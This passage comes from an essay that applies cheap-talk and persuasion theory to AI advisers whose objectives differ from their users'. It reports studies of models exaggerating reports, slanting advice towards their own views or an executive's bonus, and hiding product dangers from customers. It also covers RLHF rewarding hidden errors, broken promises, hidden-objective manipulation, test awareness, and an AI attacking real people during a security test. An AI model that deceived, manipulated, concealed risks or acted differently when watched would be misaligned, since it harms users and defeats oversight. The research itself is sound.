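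The algorithm has no model of the official, and "K" has no meaning at the start. The official is ideally rational. In every round she knows how likely the algorithm is to send each report in each state, and she commits the average share that the report implies. She does not try to teach the algorithm.

### Why babbling doesn't last

Suppose the two sides have the same objective but the algorithm starts by babbling, so the official commits 0.50 whatever she reads. The entry for "K" at a share of 0.90 then rises slightly by chance. The algorithm sends "K" a little more often at that share, and the official commits a little more than 0.50 when she reads it. This is closer to 0.90, so the reward rises and the entry rises again. When the share is 0.10, "K" now earns less than other reports, so the algorithm sends it less often, and "K" comes to mean "high" without anyone having chosen that meaning.

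Calvano and colleagues prove that only certain patterns can survive this process. Each report must cover a group of neighbouring shares, the middle share of 0.50 must have reports of its own, and neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one share. With 21 possible shares, the least informative pattern identifies 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 exactly and lumps the rest on each side into groups of two, three and four, moving outwards. The official can't tell 0.85 from 1.00, but she loses only 2% of the information that matters for her decision. This maximum loss approaches zero as the number of possible shares grows. In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the learned reports removed between 98.0% and 99.5% of her original variance.

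None of these runs ended with the algorithm revealing everything, even when it started that way. Early in training it picks many reports nearly at random, and an official who knows this reads them cautiously. She might commit 0.85 after a report of 0.95 and 0.89 after a report of 1.00. When the true share is 0.95, the algorithm then does better to report 1.00, because 0.89 is closer to 0.95 than 0.85 is. It exaggerates even though it wants exactly what she wants. As a result, the algorithm comes to send the same report for different extreme shares, and it can keep doing so after it has nearly stopped experimenting. But when it reduced its experimentation very slowly, it nearly always learned to reveal everything.

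### The escalator

With 21 possible shares and a bias above 0.025, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning, because of the reports that the adviser does not use. In ordinary cheap talk, unused reports do no harm, because the official can interpret them in the same way as the used ones. But the learning algorithm sends each report occasionally by chance. The official learns nothing from a report that is sent only by chance, so she commits 0.50.

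At a bias of 0.10, the principal commits either 0.15 or 0.65 in the best equilibrium over a continuous range. When the right share is 0.40, the adviser's target is 0.50, which is exactly what the principal commits after an unused report. The algorithm therefore learns to send that report. No report would go unused if the adviser sent several interchangeably in the same states, but small chance differences between them would then grow, as they do under babbling.

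Calvano and colleagues also prove that the algorithm can settle only at or very near an equilibrium. Since no equilibrium is stable, it never settles. In their simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest shares stayed lumped under one or more fixed reports. For shares below a cutoff, the reports revealed the share almost fully at any moment, but their meanings kept changing.

For example, suppose "A" currently means 0.20, "B" means 0.30 and "C" means 0.40. When the share is 0.20, the adviser's target is 0.30, so the algorithm learns to send "B". When the share is 0.30, it learns to send "C". Eventually it sends "A" only by chance, and the official goes back to committing 0.50 when she reads "A". That makes "A" useful for shares near the middle, so the algorithm starts sending it again for those shares. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

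As in the earlier race, the model keeps inflating its reports and the official keeps correcting for it, with no stopping point. The race can continue here because reports that drop out at the bottom return higher up with a new meaning. The official knows what every report currently means, so the inflation does her little harm. On average, both sides did better in the simulations than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. The limits on what mediators or longer conversations can achieve don't rule this out, because they assume an adviser that takes every available gain at once. The algorithm needs many rounds to learn to take each gain, and by then the official has adjusted.

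Slow learning can also lower the algorithm's own payoff. Reducing experimentation more slowly helped when the objectives matched, but with a bias, the payoff eventually fell as the reduction slowed. A developer who doesn't know whether its model is biased therefore can't choose one schedule that is best in both cases.

### An overseer who falls behind

All of this depends on the official adjusting quickly as the algorithm's reports change. If she has to learn what the reports mean, the proofs hold only if she learns so much faster than the algorithm that its behaviour looks almost constant to her. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that an official who lagged behind would get less information from the reports. The algorithm would be adapting to an interpretation she had already abandoned, so it would over-correct and its reports would become more extreme. The cycle might then widen or collapse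 into babbling. They leave the question for future work.

An official who funds drug programmes would probably lag behind changes in what the model's reports mean. She finds out what a report meant only when the programme's worth becomes clear, which may take years, and the developer may have retrained the model several times by then. Ordinary language could help her interpret the reports. When the simulations included some readers who took every report at face value, or a small penalty for using words unnaturally, the same patterns appeared but the algorithm settled on the natural vocabulary.

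The conjecture is about an official who keeps revising how she reads the reports, but always too late. If she instead never adapted and always committed the figure on the screen, a model with a bias of 0.10 would learn to report the right share plus 0.10. She would in effect be letting the model decide, which at this bias serves her better than the best equilibrium.

### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) replace the ideal official with a second learning algorithm. The state takes six values, 0.2 apart, and the overseer's algorithm chooses among 11 decisions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels from 0 to 0.5. All the runs settled, typically in less than a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium rather than a cycle.

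The reports became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the two algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium, they mostly babbled. Exact reports are an equilibrium up to a bias of about 0.1 in this game, but the algorithms used them only when the bias was almost zero.

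The two papers probably reach different results because of how the overseer treats unused reports. An ideal overseer has to treat an unused report as carrying no information, which tempts the adviser to send it. A learning overseer keeps whatever estimate she last had for it. Condorelli and Furlan found that their overseer's algorithm learned to respond to superfluous reports in ways that gave the adviser no reason to send them. Their algorithms also eventually stop experimenting, while the one in *The Algorithmic Advantage* never stops completely.

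These simulations are some evidence against a complete collapse when the overseer learns no faster than the adviser. She loses the extra information that the escalator would have given her, but still gets roughly as much as equilibrium theory allows. The one exception came when low states were more likely than high ones. The overseer's algorithm then did worse than if it had ignored the reports, and the adviser's did better. A rational overseer can't do worse by listening, and Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for why this algorithm did, though they suspect the cause is that it had several equally good decisions to choose from.

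### Do fixed weights amount to a commitment?

Developers usually leave a released model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged until the next version, so in the meantime the model can't learn from new rewards how to exploit the way an official reads its reports. It therefore resembles an adviser bound in advance to a rule more than one engaged in cheap talk.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies advisers with that kind of commitment. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no information, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law requires him to report the result in full. His best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

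Out of 100 defendants, this investigation gives a "guilty" result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A "guilty" result is therefore right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She gets 70% of verdicts right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

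If the prosecutor were free to report anything, he would always report "guilty" and the judge would ignore him. If he announced an investigation but secretly replaced it with one that always returned "guilty", a judge who trusted the announcement would convict everyone and be right 30% of the time. The judge therefore has to know which investigation the prosecutor is actually using.

Commitment also changes the effect of diverging objectives. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make communication less informative. In their example, the prosecutor wants a conviction however small the chance of guilt. Suppose the judge needed less certainty to convict. Her preferences would be closer to the prosecutor's, but he could persuade her with a less informative report.

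| Chance of guilt the judge requires | Innocent defendants reported as guilty | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 75% |
| 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% |

The judge who is hardest to persuade gets the most accurate investigation.

In the official's problem with squared losses, both sides prefer more informative reports, so an adviser who can commit to a reporting rule does best to commit to full revelation, however large the bias *b* is. At a bias of 0.30, cheap talk would convey nothing and leave the adviser with an expected loss of 0.173. A binding promise to report the exact share would reduce that loss to 0.09 and the official's to zero. The best rule depends on the adviser's objective, however. An adviser whose payoff is concave in the official's beliefs does best to reveal nothing.

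The learning algorithm does not find such rules by itself. Calvano and colleagues point out that when it tries a different report, the official can't see that it is experimenting, so she can't respond to the change. It also ignores how using a report in a new state changes what that report means in other states. A developer could account for both effects by comparing whole versions of a model, giving officials time to learn how each version reports and keeping the one with the best overall results.

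### Who commits, and who can see the rule

*Information Bargaining* (2025) splits commitment into three steps: the sender chooses a rule, promises the receiver to follow it, and then does so. With an AI model, the developer chooses the rule through training. Fixing the weights helps ensure that the model follows the rule, but the official can't learn what the rule is just from knowing that the weights are fixed. The earlier results on competing models have the same problem, because they assume that developers commit in advance.

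Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is plausible, and in several of them an outsider can check the rule. Medical researchers, for example, must register a trial's design before they enrol any patients. Nobody can read a model's reporting rule from its weights, so the official would have to estimate it from cases whose answers she knows. Suppose 30% of programmes are good and the model endorses all of those. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, its endorsements are worth following only if it endorses fewer than 3/7 of the bad ones. If she tests it on 100 bad programmes and it endorses 43, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 33%, where she should follow its endorsements, to 53%, where she should ignore them.

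Fixed weights may not even fix the model's strategy, because they determine how it responds to all its input, which may include information about the official. If her instructions mention that she subtracts 0.10 from every figure, a capable model could add 0.20 without any change to its weights. Its reports would still be cheap talk. Fixed weights come close to commitment only if the model's reports don't depend on its prediction of how she will interpret them.

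The developer may also replace the model without telling her. Frechette (2017) describes an experimental game that covers this possibility. The sender announces a rule, learns the state, and can then secretly revise the rule. The announced rule produces the message with probability ρ, and the revised one produces it otherwise. The game is cheap talk when ρ is 0 and Bayesian persuasion when ρ is 1.

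In the prosecutor's case, the game has a sharp threshold at ρ = 4/7. At or above it, he can still get 60% of defendants convicted by announcing a more honest rule to make up for his later revisions. At ρ = 0.8, the announced rule would report only 2/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. Below the threshold, even a fully honest rule can't make up for the revisions, and the judge acquits everyone. For the official, ρ could be the chance that the version she tested is the version that wrote her report.

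### Raters who see only part of the outcome

In these models, the adviser's reward depends on the true state, but developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's ratings or from a second model trained to predict them. The raters may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that such training can favour whatever looks best to the rater. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a rater who sees no errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and she values success at 1 and failure at 0. A failed installation then earns 0.8 if the assistant hides the errors and 0 if it shows them. This problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly from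 that, as the ideal official in *The Algorithmic Advantage* does.

Experimental evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect is weaker than it first seemed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training made people approve more answers while barely improving correctness. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 18 on programming tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the experimenters had cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups, without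 human raters, and they still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points to other evidence, citing earlier findings that raters tend to prefer answers that match users' beliefs and noting that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that rewards for agreement also explain why models give way when users challenge them, although the study could not examine the models' internals.

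## What do language models report when their payoff conflicts with the user's?

A model that had an incentive to mislead during training won't necessarily mislead anyone afterward, so researchers have given models a conflict of interest and recorded what they report. Economists had already run similar experiments with people, which provide a baseline.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had people play Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory. Advisers conveyed less information as the two sides' preferences diverged, as the theory predicts, but consistently conveyed more than predicted. Average payoffs were still very close to those in the most informative equilibrium.

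In experiments of this kind, people seldom report intervals. According to *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), they tend to add some amount to the true number. In that paper's own experiment, the state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the adviser wanted a decision either 40 or 80 above it, a bias of 0.2 or 0.4 as a fraction of the range. When advisers could send only a number, decisions at the larger bias missed the state by about 50 on average, no better than ignoring the adviser. At the smaller bias they missed by about 37, compared with 41 in the best equilibrium. Everyone played the larger bias first, so practice may explain part of the improvement at the smaller bias.

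### Models announce the state plus the bias

Language models exaggerate as people do, but much more consistently. In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the models' messages typically equaled the state plus the bias. The study covers eight models, five bias levels and five versions of the prompt, with 200 states for most combinations and 39,569 calls in total. Four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

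Three of the prompts differ only in emphasis. One is neutral, one tells the model to maximise its own payoff, and one tells it that accurate and honest communication is important. The table gives average normalised mutual information under these three prompts. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls.

| Bias *b* | Models' reports | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
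| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The reports became less informative as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still conveyed about four and a half times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. The models' typical losses imply that an overseer who corrected for the exaggeration would have been left with a residual variance of about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in that equilibrium.

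Emphasising payoffs or honesty made almost no difference. The models inflated their figures even when the prompt asked for honesty.

### Whether the models could have been vaguer

A model might reveal the state only because it cannot work out a vaguer report. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a fourth prompt that gave the models the number of intervals in the best equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

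The first analysis missed this result because of an error in the software that stood in for the overseer. The software took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the states, which works if every message is just a number. With the new prompt, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and give the range from 0.51 to 0.74 in another. The software read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the software found only two intervals and a mutual information of 0.17.

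Decoding intervals, single values and labels separately corrected the error and raised the figure to 0.54. The percentages above come from an added check that involves no fitting. It extracts the interval stated in the message and tests whether that interval matches one of the theory's intervals and contains the true state.

The fifth prompt specified two more intervals than the bias allows, so no equilibrium of that size existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a correct interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often replied with labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success may have come from putting whatever number it was given into a standard formula, which was very likely in the models' training data.

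### Why full revelation doesn't prove honesty

No model adopted the equilibrium report without being told about it, but doing so would have increased their losses, because the simulated overseer corrected for the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed the state to this overseer had an expected loss of 0.0144. The two-interval report would have raised that to 0.0496. When the prompt suggested the number of intervals, losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

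The same messages would also suit a model trying to exploit a credulous reader, who would commit exactly the model's target. The prompt didn't describe how the reader would interpret messages, so the models' figures could reflect an expectation of either kind of reader.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness is to their advantage. A yes-or-no decision would test this, because a model that wants approvals can get more of them by giving a broad endorsement than by revealing each programme's merit.

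### Advice that leans towards the model's own opinion

Outside such games, users ask for advice in ordinary language and nobody tells them the model's bias. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied 220 questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made six models choose a side on each question to establish each model's own position. In new conversations, they asked the models to argue for one side, help with a hypothetical case, or advise the user on a decision the user faced. In the last two kinds of request, the user mentioned leaning towards one side.

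Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 by how strongly it supported either side, with positive scores for the side the tested model had chosen. Suppose a model's replies score +3 when the user favors the same side as the model and −1 when the user favors the other side. The average of the two scores, 1, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference between them, 2, measures the influence of the user's.

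When asked for an argument, all six models argued either side almost equally well. The requested side's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and that of the model's own side was close to zero. In the hypothetical cases, every model's own position had more influence. The models differed most clearly on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. When they had to choose, Muse had taken a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%, so a neutral reply from Muse was much more likely to leave out a strong position.

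In the hypothetical cases across all topics, the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it had chosen the other side, and in 16% when it had chosen the same side. Most of these critical replies did not disclose that the model had its own view.

| Model | Replies that criticised the user's position | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
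| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

If a model is as likely to agree with a user as to disagree, a one-sidedly critical reply means there is about a 74% chance that it disagrees. The user learns something about the model's position, but may mistake this for information about the question.

Pradhan and colleagues also found evidence that the models' positions caused the slant. In the three models whose internals they could examine, a simple statistical classifier could detect from the internal activity whether the model agreed with the user. They then pushed that activity in the opposite direction. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical cases went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's also reversed, but Muse's barely moved on the moral questions. The same intervention had little effect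 when the models argued an assigned side. The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, though a weaker one moved the model in the same direction.

These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't measure how much users learned about a state. Models also scored every reply, and the study had no human ratings to compare with their scores.

### Advice that leans towards somebody else's interest

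A model can also slant its advice without having a position of its own. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either $40,000 above that target or $30,000 below it. The model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Its instructions always asked for objective recommendations, and the facts about the investment were the same for all three.

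Across 5,757 trials, models reporting to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. The increase was 3.5 points for those reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. When the investment had no effect on operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference.

The evidence for loyalty specifically is weaker. The gap of 3.8 points between the chief executive and the auditor narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, even in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.065). A follow-up with four models is more convincing. All of them reported to the chief executive, and the risk of losing the bonus increased cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

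Some recommendations seemed to fit the target closely. Cutting a $75,000 research budget to $45,000 would have been just enough to save the bonus. When the bonus was at risk, 9.7% of the recommendations to the chief executive on that budget were between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when the bonus was safe.

In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would sacrifice. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 7.8 points without DeepSeek R1, whose results went strongly the other way, and 4.2 with it. Most of the 7.8 points came from models cutting less when they reported to the auditor, so the result is only modest evidence that models knowingly sacrifice a company's future for their superior's bonus.

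When they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at risk, five of the eight models increased the cuts they recommended by an average of 13.8 points, and the other three didn't increase them. A board that corrected for the average effect by subtracting 8 points from every recommendation would correct the five too little and distort the advice of the other three. Instructing the model that the bonus must not influence the recommendation worked better, reducing the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models tested.

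Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models as sales assistants in 32 scenarios where the more profitable products were also more likely to harm the customer. The models' instructions ranged from neutral ones to an order to treat revenue as the only measure of success and leave out any warning that might delay a purchase. One model played the customer, and another scored the assistant's replies from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

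| Model | Catastrophic failures under the strongest pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from consulting a doctor. No model was significantly more cautious when the potential harm was greater, and five complied more. The study compared different scenarios rather than changing the stakes within one, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of that pattern. Human ratings agreed closely with the scoring model's (a correlation of 0.84).

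A failure rate this high can leave reports informative but unsafe to rely on. For example, if one in five supplements were dangerous for a customer and a sales assistant concealed half of the dangers, one in nine of its reassurances would be false.

### Exaggeration in numbers and slant in prose

In the numerical game, a reader who knows how far the report is shifted can subtract that amount. Advice in prose is often slanted by leaving things out, and knowing this doesn't tell the reader what is missing.

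Suppose the trials of a drug produce ten findings, and a model that favours spending reports the three most favourable. The official reads about three good findings whether four or nine of the ten were good. Even if she knows exactly how the model chose them, she learns only that at least three were good, so she cannot correct for the model's bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

The official would also struggle to learn how the model tends to report, because she gets reports about different programmes, in different words. The simulated overseer in the benchmark had many messages about known states, all sent under the same bias. Even the researchers misread clearly stated intervals when the format changed.

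Prose can also convey more information, though. When Minozzi and Woon let advisers write freely instead of sending only a numerical message, decisions followed the hidden number more closely. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.64, and the average error fell from 44 to 39. But most of the clear gain in payoffs went to advisers, and it came when the bias was larger. Participants could also write the hidden number in their messages, whereas an adviser on a drug programme often has no such number to report, because no single number captures everything that matters. An official could ask for both a numerical estimate and a complete list of findings, and at least check whether they are consistent.

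### Whose payoff is it?

In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the adviser receives the payoff, whereas the benchmark's payoff is only a formula in the prompt, and the model receives nothing if the decision matches its target. The sales assistants' objective also came from their instructions, so their failures may show how far models obey whoever deploys them rather than what they would pursue on their own. The difference matters to a developer deciding how to fix the problem, but a customer who can't see the instructions is falsely reassured in either case.

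Stated payoffs can still influence models strongly. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the rules and payoffs of six group games. The researchers assigned each model a public promise about its next move, then let it choose the move in private. On average, models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the broken promises served the model's own stated payoff. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the promises were assigned, however, breaking one is not quite the same as choosing to send a false report.

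Pradhan and colleagues come closest to testing a model's own objective, since they never told the models which position to favour. The strength of such preferences may depend on the task, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models' preferences among outcomes barely affected the quality of their written work. None of these experiments tests a model that has both its own objective and far more knowledge than the official, the combination that would worry her most.

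### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently if it believes it is being tested. The benchmark's neutral prompt tells the model that it is playing a communication game, so there is no hidden test to detect. The sales scenarios list profit margins beside dangerous products, which a model could easily recognise as artificial. Pradhan and colleagues' questions look more like ordinary requests.

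Recent models often take into account that a situation may be a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made Mythos 5.2's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

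The missing information could considerably change an experiment's conclusions. Suppose a model slants its reports in 20% of trials and suspects a test in 43% of them. If it never slants a report when it suspects a test, it slants 35% of its reports in the remaining trials. If it slants reports only when it suspects a test, because it thinks nothing real is at stake, the rate in the remaining trials is zero. An experimenter who knows only the overall rate can't tell these cases apart.

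Comparisons between conditions are less vulnerable to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. So and Imas changed little more than whom the model reported to, and any suspicion that affected all the recommendations equally would cancel out. The comparison would be distorted if some versions looked more like a test of loyalty than others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They test models in simulated jobs at an AI company and measure whether the models can distinguish evaluations from real use.

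Researchers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that reviews models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated doesn't excuse bad behaviour, however. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi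 and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a simulation, because it may be behaving well only for the test. So Grok 4.1's false reassurances are stronger evidence of how it might treat real customers than Claude Opus 4.5's clean record is of how Claude might treat them.

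## Do people discount advice from an AI with hidden objectives?

If the health official ignores her model's reports and commits half the fund, her expected squared error is 0.083, whatever the model's bias. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that she will ignore a strongly biased model, but only because it assumes that she understands the model's incentives. If she instead believes every figure and the model has a bias of 0.50, it will report the right share plus 0.50, or the whole fund if that sum is above 1. Her expected squared error is then 0.167, twice what it would be if she ignored the reports.

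### Credulous and careful readers

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender with a mixed audience. Credulous readers believe every message literally, while careful ones know how much the sender exaggerates. One of their applications is a financial analyst who publishes a forecast and cares about the market's average response. If a share α of investors is credulous and losses are squared distances, the analyst reports

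$$m(\omega)=\omega+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

With a bias *b* of 0.10 and half the investors credulous, the analyst reports 0.60 when the true value is 0.40. Careful investors subtract 0.20 and act on 0.40, while credulous ones act on 0.60. The average response is 0.50, which is the analyst's target, so the analyst has no reason to report anything else. If only a tenth of investors were credulous, the analyst would have to mislead them much further, reporting 1.40, to get the same average.

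Exact reports are possible here because values have no upper limit. The official's fund does have a limit, and *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) solves that case. In their model, the sender faces one reader and doesn't know whether she is credulous. The sender still adds *b*/α in low states but groups the highest states together, as with lying costs, because no report can exceed the maximum. The table applies their solution to a bias of 0.10.

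| Chance that the official is credulous | Exaggeration | Squared error if she is credulous | Squared error if she is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.009 | not applicable |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.0012 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.117 | 0.0053 |
| 0% (best equilibrium) | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0308 |

In the 50% case, the model reports 0.60 when the right share is 0.40. Its target is 0.50, so a careful official, who chooses 0.40, falls short by 0.10, and a credulous one, who chooses 0.60, overshoots by 0.10. A slightly higher report would move the careful official closer to the target and the credulous one the same amount further from it. Squared losses grow faster at greater distances, so the model would be worse off. The risk of overshooting with a credulous official makes the report believable to a careful one, who learns far more than she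 would if every official were careful.

The credulous official pays for this. When only a quarter of officials are like her, she would do better to ignore the report altogether.

But a careful official has to know both the model's bias and how likely the model thinks she is to be credulous, because the exaggeration depends on both. Kartik and colleagues note that the sender's belief is enough to cause exaggeration, even if it is wrong. If the model's estimate is 25% and she assumes it is 50%, she subtracts 0.20 from a figure that is 0.40 too high.

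### Warnings and their side effects

Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people to be careful can make advice less accurate on average. Suppose a campaign reduces the share of credulous officials from a half to a quarter. The squared error of the officials it reaches falls from 0.035 to 0.005. But the model now exaggerates more, so the error of those who are still credulous rises from 0.035 to 0.117. The average error across all officials rises from 0.018 to 0.033.

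Reducing the model's bias has no such side effect. If half the officials are credulous, halving the bias to 0.05 cuts a credulous official's error from 0.035 to 0.009, and careful officials also benefit.

The developer may not want to remove the bias. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a bank gains by separating its research from its investment business because its reports become more informative. Kartik and colleagues point out that a bank with credulous clients can profit from deceiving them, which may justify a law requiring the separation. A developer whose model steered credulous users towards a sponsor's products would have the same reason to keep the bias.

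The results above describe one equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani show that when credulous readers are rare enough, each of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria can survive, including babbling. But they find it somewhat implausible that a careful official would take an unexpectedly high figure as a sign that the right share was low, as these equilibria require.

### Advisers that score points for bad decisions

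Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested how credulous people are towards AI in an experiment with 233 participants. The study was first released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the published version. Each participant considered three decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every decision had four options. One best fitted the needs stated in the scenario, and the others had recognisable flaws, such as recommending a product that didn't exist or one with a costly subscription.

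Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best. A third group's adviser had the same hidden objective and a list of established psychological tactics. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had access to the participant's personality profile.

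| | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, hidden objective | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Odds ratio, hidden objective and tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |
| Called the neutral adviser helpful | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Called the two misaligned advisers helpful | 86.8% and 78.9% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

The odds ratios compare the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the best one after advice from an AI with hidden objectives with those odds after neutral advice. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) wrongly reports them as people choosing badly five to eight times more often. If 12% of people preferred the promoted option after neutral advice, an odds ratio of 8 would raise that to 52%, a little over four times as many. The shift towards inferior options was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

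Users' ratings were a poor guide to whether an adviser was misaligned. Suppose half of all purchase advisers are neutral and the rest are split evenly between the two misaligned kinds. Hearing that a user found one helpful lowers the chance that it is misaligned only from 50% to 46%. A complaint would raise the chance from 50% to 87%, but that figure depends on a single dissatisfied user in a neutral group of about forty.

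Some participants noticed without prompting that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The experiment can't show how well people discount advice once they know about such a motive, because it warned none of the groups. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the products had no brand names, so participants had little information besides a short description and what the adviser told them.

A warning may not be enough to make people discount a biased AI's advice. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a biased autocomplete tool. Their opinions moved towards the tool's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. However, an official might be more alert to bias when weighing a recommendation than when accepting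 a suggested phrase.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

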